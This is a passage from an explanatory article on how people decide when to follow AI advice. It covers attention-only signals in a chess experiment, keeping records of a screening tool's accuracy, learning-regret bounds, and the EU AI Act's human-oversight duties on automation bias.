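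The experiments were small, with 30 people per group for the science questions and 20 for the diagnoses. The method also requires a measure of how much people trust the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason tried five ways of inferring this from earlier answers, but none reliably identified moments of high or low trust. A hospital could ask its doctors to rate their trust after every patient, but few doctors would put up with this for long. If the AI is much better than the person, high trust is justified and counter-arguments could do harm.

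### Signals that only call for attention

People can't copy a wrong answer if the AI doesn't give one. In an experiment by Poulidis, Ge and colleagues, about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles, played full games. In some games, an AI revealed the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it flagged the same moments as important but didn't suggest a move. They also played some games without help.

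Players did better when the AI revealed the best move or only flagged the moment than when it gave no help. Revealing the move helped more at that moment, but on the moves that followed, players made more mistakes, took longer and struggled to get back into the game. INSEAD Knowledge quotes one player telling the researchers, "I got lazy and just trusted the (action) signals without calculating." When the AI only flagged the moment, players thought harder, and their later moves improved too. Expert players got over 70% of the benefit of a revealed move from a flag alone, while weaker players got less.

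The revealed moves were excellent, so this problem differs from accepting wrong advice. Players had trouble afterwards, when they had to continue from a position they hadn't thought through. A doctor who accepts a treatment plan without working out the reasons for it could have the same trouble if the patient reacts badly the next day.

Chess also suits this method unusually well because chess programs are so strong that a moment they flag as critical almost certainly is. By contrast, two in three of the screening tool's flags are false. A missing flag also suggests that a patient needs less attention, and a doctor who looks closely only at flagged patients will miss the 5 ill ones among the 860 without a flag.

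### Keeping a record

People can also learn for themselves when to trust a model if they find out how the cases turned out. For example, the doctor who disagreed with the screening tool about 100 patients could have learned from their outcomes that the tool was right in 80% of the disagreements over clear scans but only 30% of those over blurred ones.

Suppose the doctor now starts a record. For each patient, the doctor writes down their own answer before looking at the tool's, and notes whether the scan is clear or blurred. If the two answers differ, the doctor later adds which was right. To avoid jumping to conclusions from the first few cases, the doctor starts as if the tool had already been right in 2 of 4 disagreements of each kind. The estimated chance that the tool is right in the next one is then

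(times the tool was right + 2) / (disagreements + 4)

Here is how the estimates would develop if the results matched the true rates exactly.

| Disagreements of each kind | Clear scans, tool right | Estimate | Blurred scans, tool right | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 10 | 8 | 71% | 3 | 36% |
| 40 | 32 | 77% | 12 | 32% |

After 10 disagreements with the tool on clear scans and 10 on blurred ones, the record supports following the tool on clear scans and overruling it on blurred ones, if the two errors are equally bad. One more disagreement on a blurred scan would raise the estimated chance that the tool is right in such cases from 36% to 40% if the tool was right, or lower it to 33% if it was wrong.

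The record has to include the type of scan. A doctor who pooled all 20 disagreements would find that the tool was right in 11 of them, estimate its chance of being right at 54%, and follow it every time. The doctor would then get 55 in 100 disagreements right instead of 75.

Ten cases can give a misleading picture of the tool's accuracy. If its true rate on blurred scans is 30%, there is about a 5% chance that it will be right in 6 or more of the first 10, which would make following it look like the better choice. If it is right in 12 out of 40, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 17% to 47%, so the doctor can be fairly sure that the tool is less accurate than they are on blurred scans.

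When the errors aren't equally bad, the doctor should record flags and all-clears separately. Suppose the AI's flags on blurred scans are right 36% of the time when the doctor disagrees with them. The doctor is right more often than the AI about these patients, but should still treat them if the action threshold is 9%.

A record can also mislead if the cases are badly chosen, so the doctor should follow up a random few of the patients sent home as well as those treated. Someone who uses a chatbot for tax questions could check every tenth answer against the official guidance. Checking only the answers that looked suspicious would make the chatbot seem worse than it is and would miss its convincing mistakes. After a major update to the model, it makes sense to start a new record and give the old one only the weight of a few cases.

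### How fast people could learn

More detailed records contain more information but take longer to build up. In the card game from an earlier section, the AI gave one of 13 scores in three of the groups, and researchers can sort players' own confidence into four levels. Someone who kept a separate record for every combination of score and confidence level would have 52 records, many with hardly any cases.

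Corvelo Benz, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2026), in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, work out how much this slows learning down. They measure it by regret, which is how much worse a learner's decisions are in total, over *T* cases, than those of someone who knew the best rule from the start. Let *H* be the number of levels of the person's confidence and *B* the number of scores the AI can give. They prove that, whatever method the learner uses, there are situations in which the expected regret grows at least in proportion to

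√(*H* × *B* × *T*)

Learning can be faster if the AI's confidence is aligned with the person's, meaning that the chance of illness never falls when either one rises. For each level of their own confidence, the doctor then needs to learn only one cut-off, above which they should act on the tool's score. If treating patients at 60% has proved worthwhile, treating similar patients at 70% must be worthwhile too, so every case teaches the doctor something about many scores. The researchers give a method whose regret grows at most in proportion to

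√(*H* × *T* × log *T*)

The number of possible scores no longer appears in the formula, so as far as this limit is concerned, a designer can use a finer scale without slowing the learner down. In both formulas, the average regret per case falls roughly with the square root of the number of cases, so halving it takes about four times as many cases. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they don't give the number of patients a doctor would need.

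Corvelo Benz and colleagues tested learning methods on recorded data from the card game and four other tasks, such as recognising sarcasm. Methods that assumed a cut-off had less regret than a method that kept a separate record for every combination, even though the alignment was imperfect. The exception was a task about people's incomes, where a higher AI score often didn't mean a higher chance.

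The learners were computer programs, which keep every case and don't give dramatic ones extra weight. They also received the correct answer every time, whatever they decided. People learn less reliably, as the contrast between the quiz teams and the physicians with the fictitious drug suggests.

### Which methods improve discrimination

A method improves discrimination if it widens the gap between the share of right advice that people follow and the share of wrong advice that they follow. In the used-car experiment, the gap was 11.6 percentage points with the overall verdict alone and 12.8 with all the verdicts and explanations. In the test with Llama 3.1, it was 16.5 points without the adaptive arguments and 31.8 with them. (The car figures cover every case and the Llama figures only disagreements at moments of low or high trust, so the improvements are only roughly comparable.)

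Confidence scores can also widen the gap if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Unlike adaptive arguments, they don't require anyone to measure the user's trust. If a model gives no useful scores, a record of how often it is right on each type of case could widen the gap instead, but the evidence for this comes from arithmetic and computer programs, not from people who kept such a record.

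Coarser signals and most explanations mainly made people follow the AI more. Deciding before seeing the AI's advice made people follow it more in some studies and less in others. Where people reject too much good advice, persuading them to accept more of it may still be the easiest improvement. But a designer has to know beforehand whether the people or the AI are more accurate, and the same display could become harmful if the model got worse or moved to a task that people did better.

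Attention signals don't fit this comparison because they don't give an answer to follow. They are worth trying where experts have time to think and will face the consequences of their decisions themselves.

### From the laboratory to work

A pause or a counter-argument that makes people think at first may become something they click past after a month. The experiments with used cars, students and science questions each took people about 15 to 17 minutes, so they were too short to test this.

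The simulated AIs were also wrong unusually often, between about a quarter and half of the time. This gave researchers enough errors to study and participants good reason to stay alert. At work, a model might be wrong in 2% of cases. Someone who handled 50 cases a week would then see about one error a week and need most of a year to build a personal record of 40. With fewer errors to catch, the benefit of catching them would also be smaller, so a method that also made people reject some right advice could easily do more harm than good.

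The methods also differ in how much time they take. Explanations, pauses and separate first answers all add time, while a two-level signal made the loan specialists faster. Rosbach and colleagues found that an AI's estimate influenced pathologists more under time pressure, so the slower methods may be hardest to use where people need them most.

Many experiments also allow only two answers, while real decisions often allow something in between. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), participants chose a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. They moved towards the treatments the AI mentioned, and the size of this shift did not differ significantly between good and poor advice. But when the advice was poor, choosing a treatment one step away from the AI's helped protect the quality of their decisions. With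 only two options, each of these choices would have to be counted as either following the AI or rejecting it.

### The legal duty on automation bias

The EU AI Act will require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many of those used in lending, hiring and medicine. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, override their output and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on that output automatically or too much. Organisations that use the systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

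These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as assessing creditworthiness, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

The Act lets providers and organisations decide how to make people aware of automation bias, and it mentions only the danger of relying on AI too much. Training a hospital's doctors to be more suspicious of every recommendation could cause them to miss more illnesses if the tool is usually right when they disagree with it.
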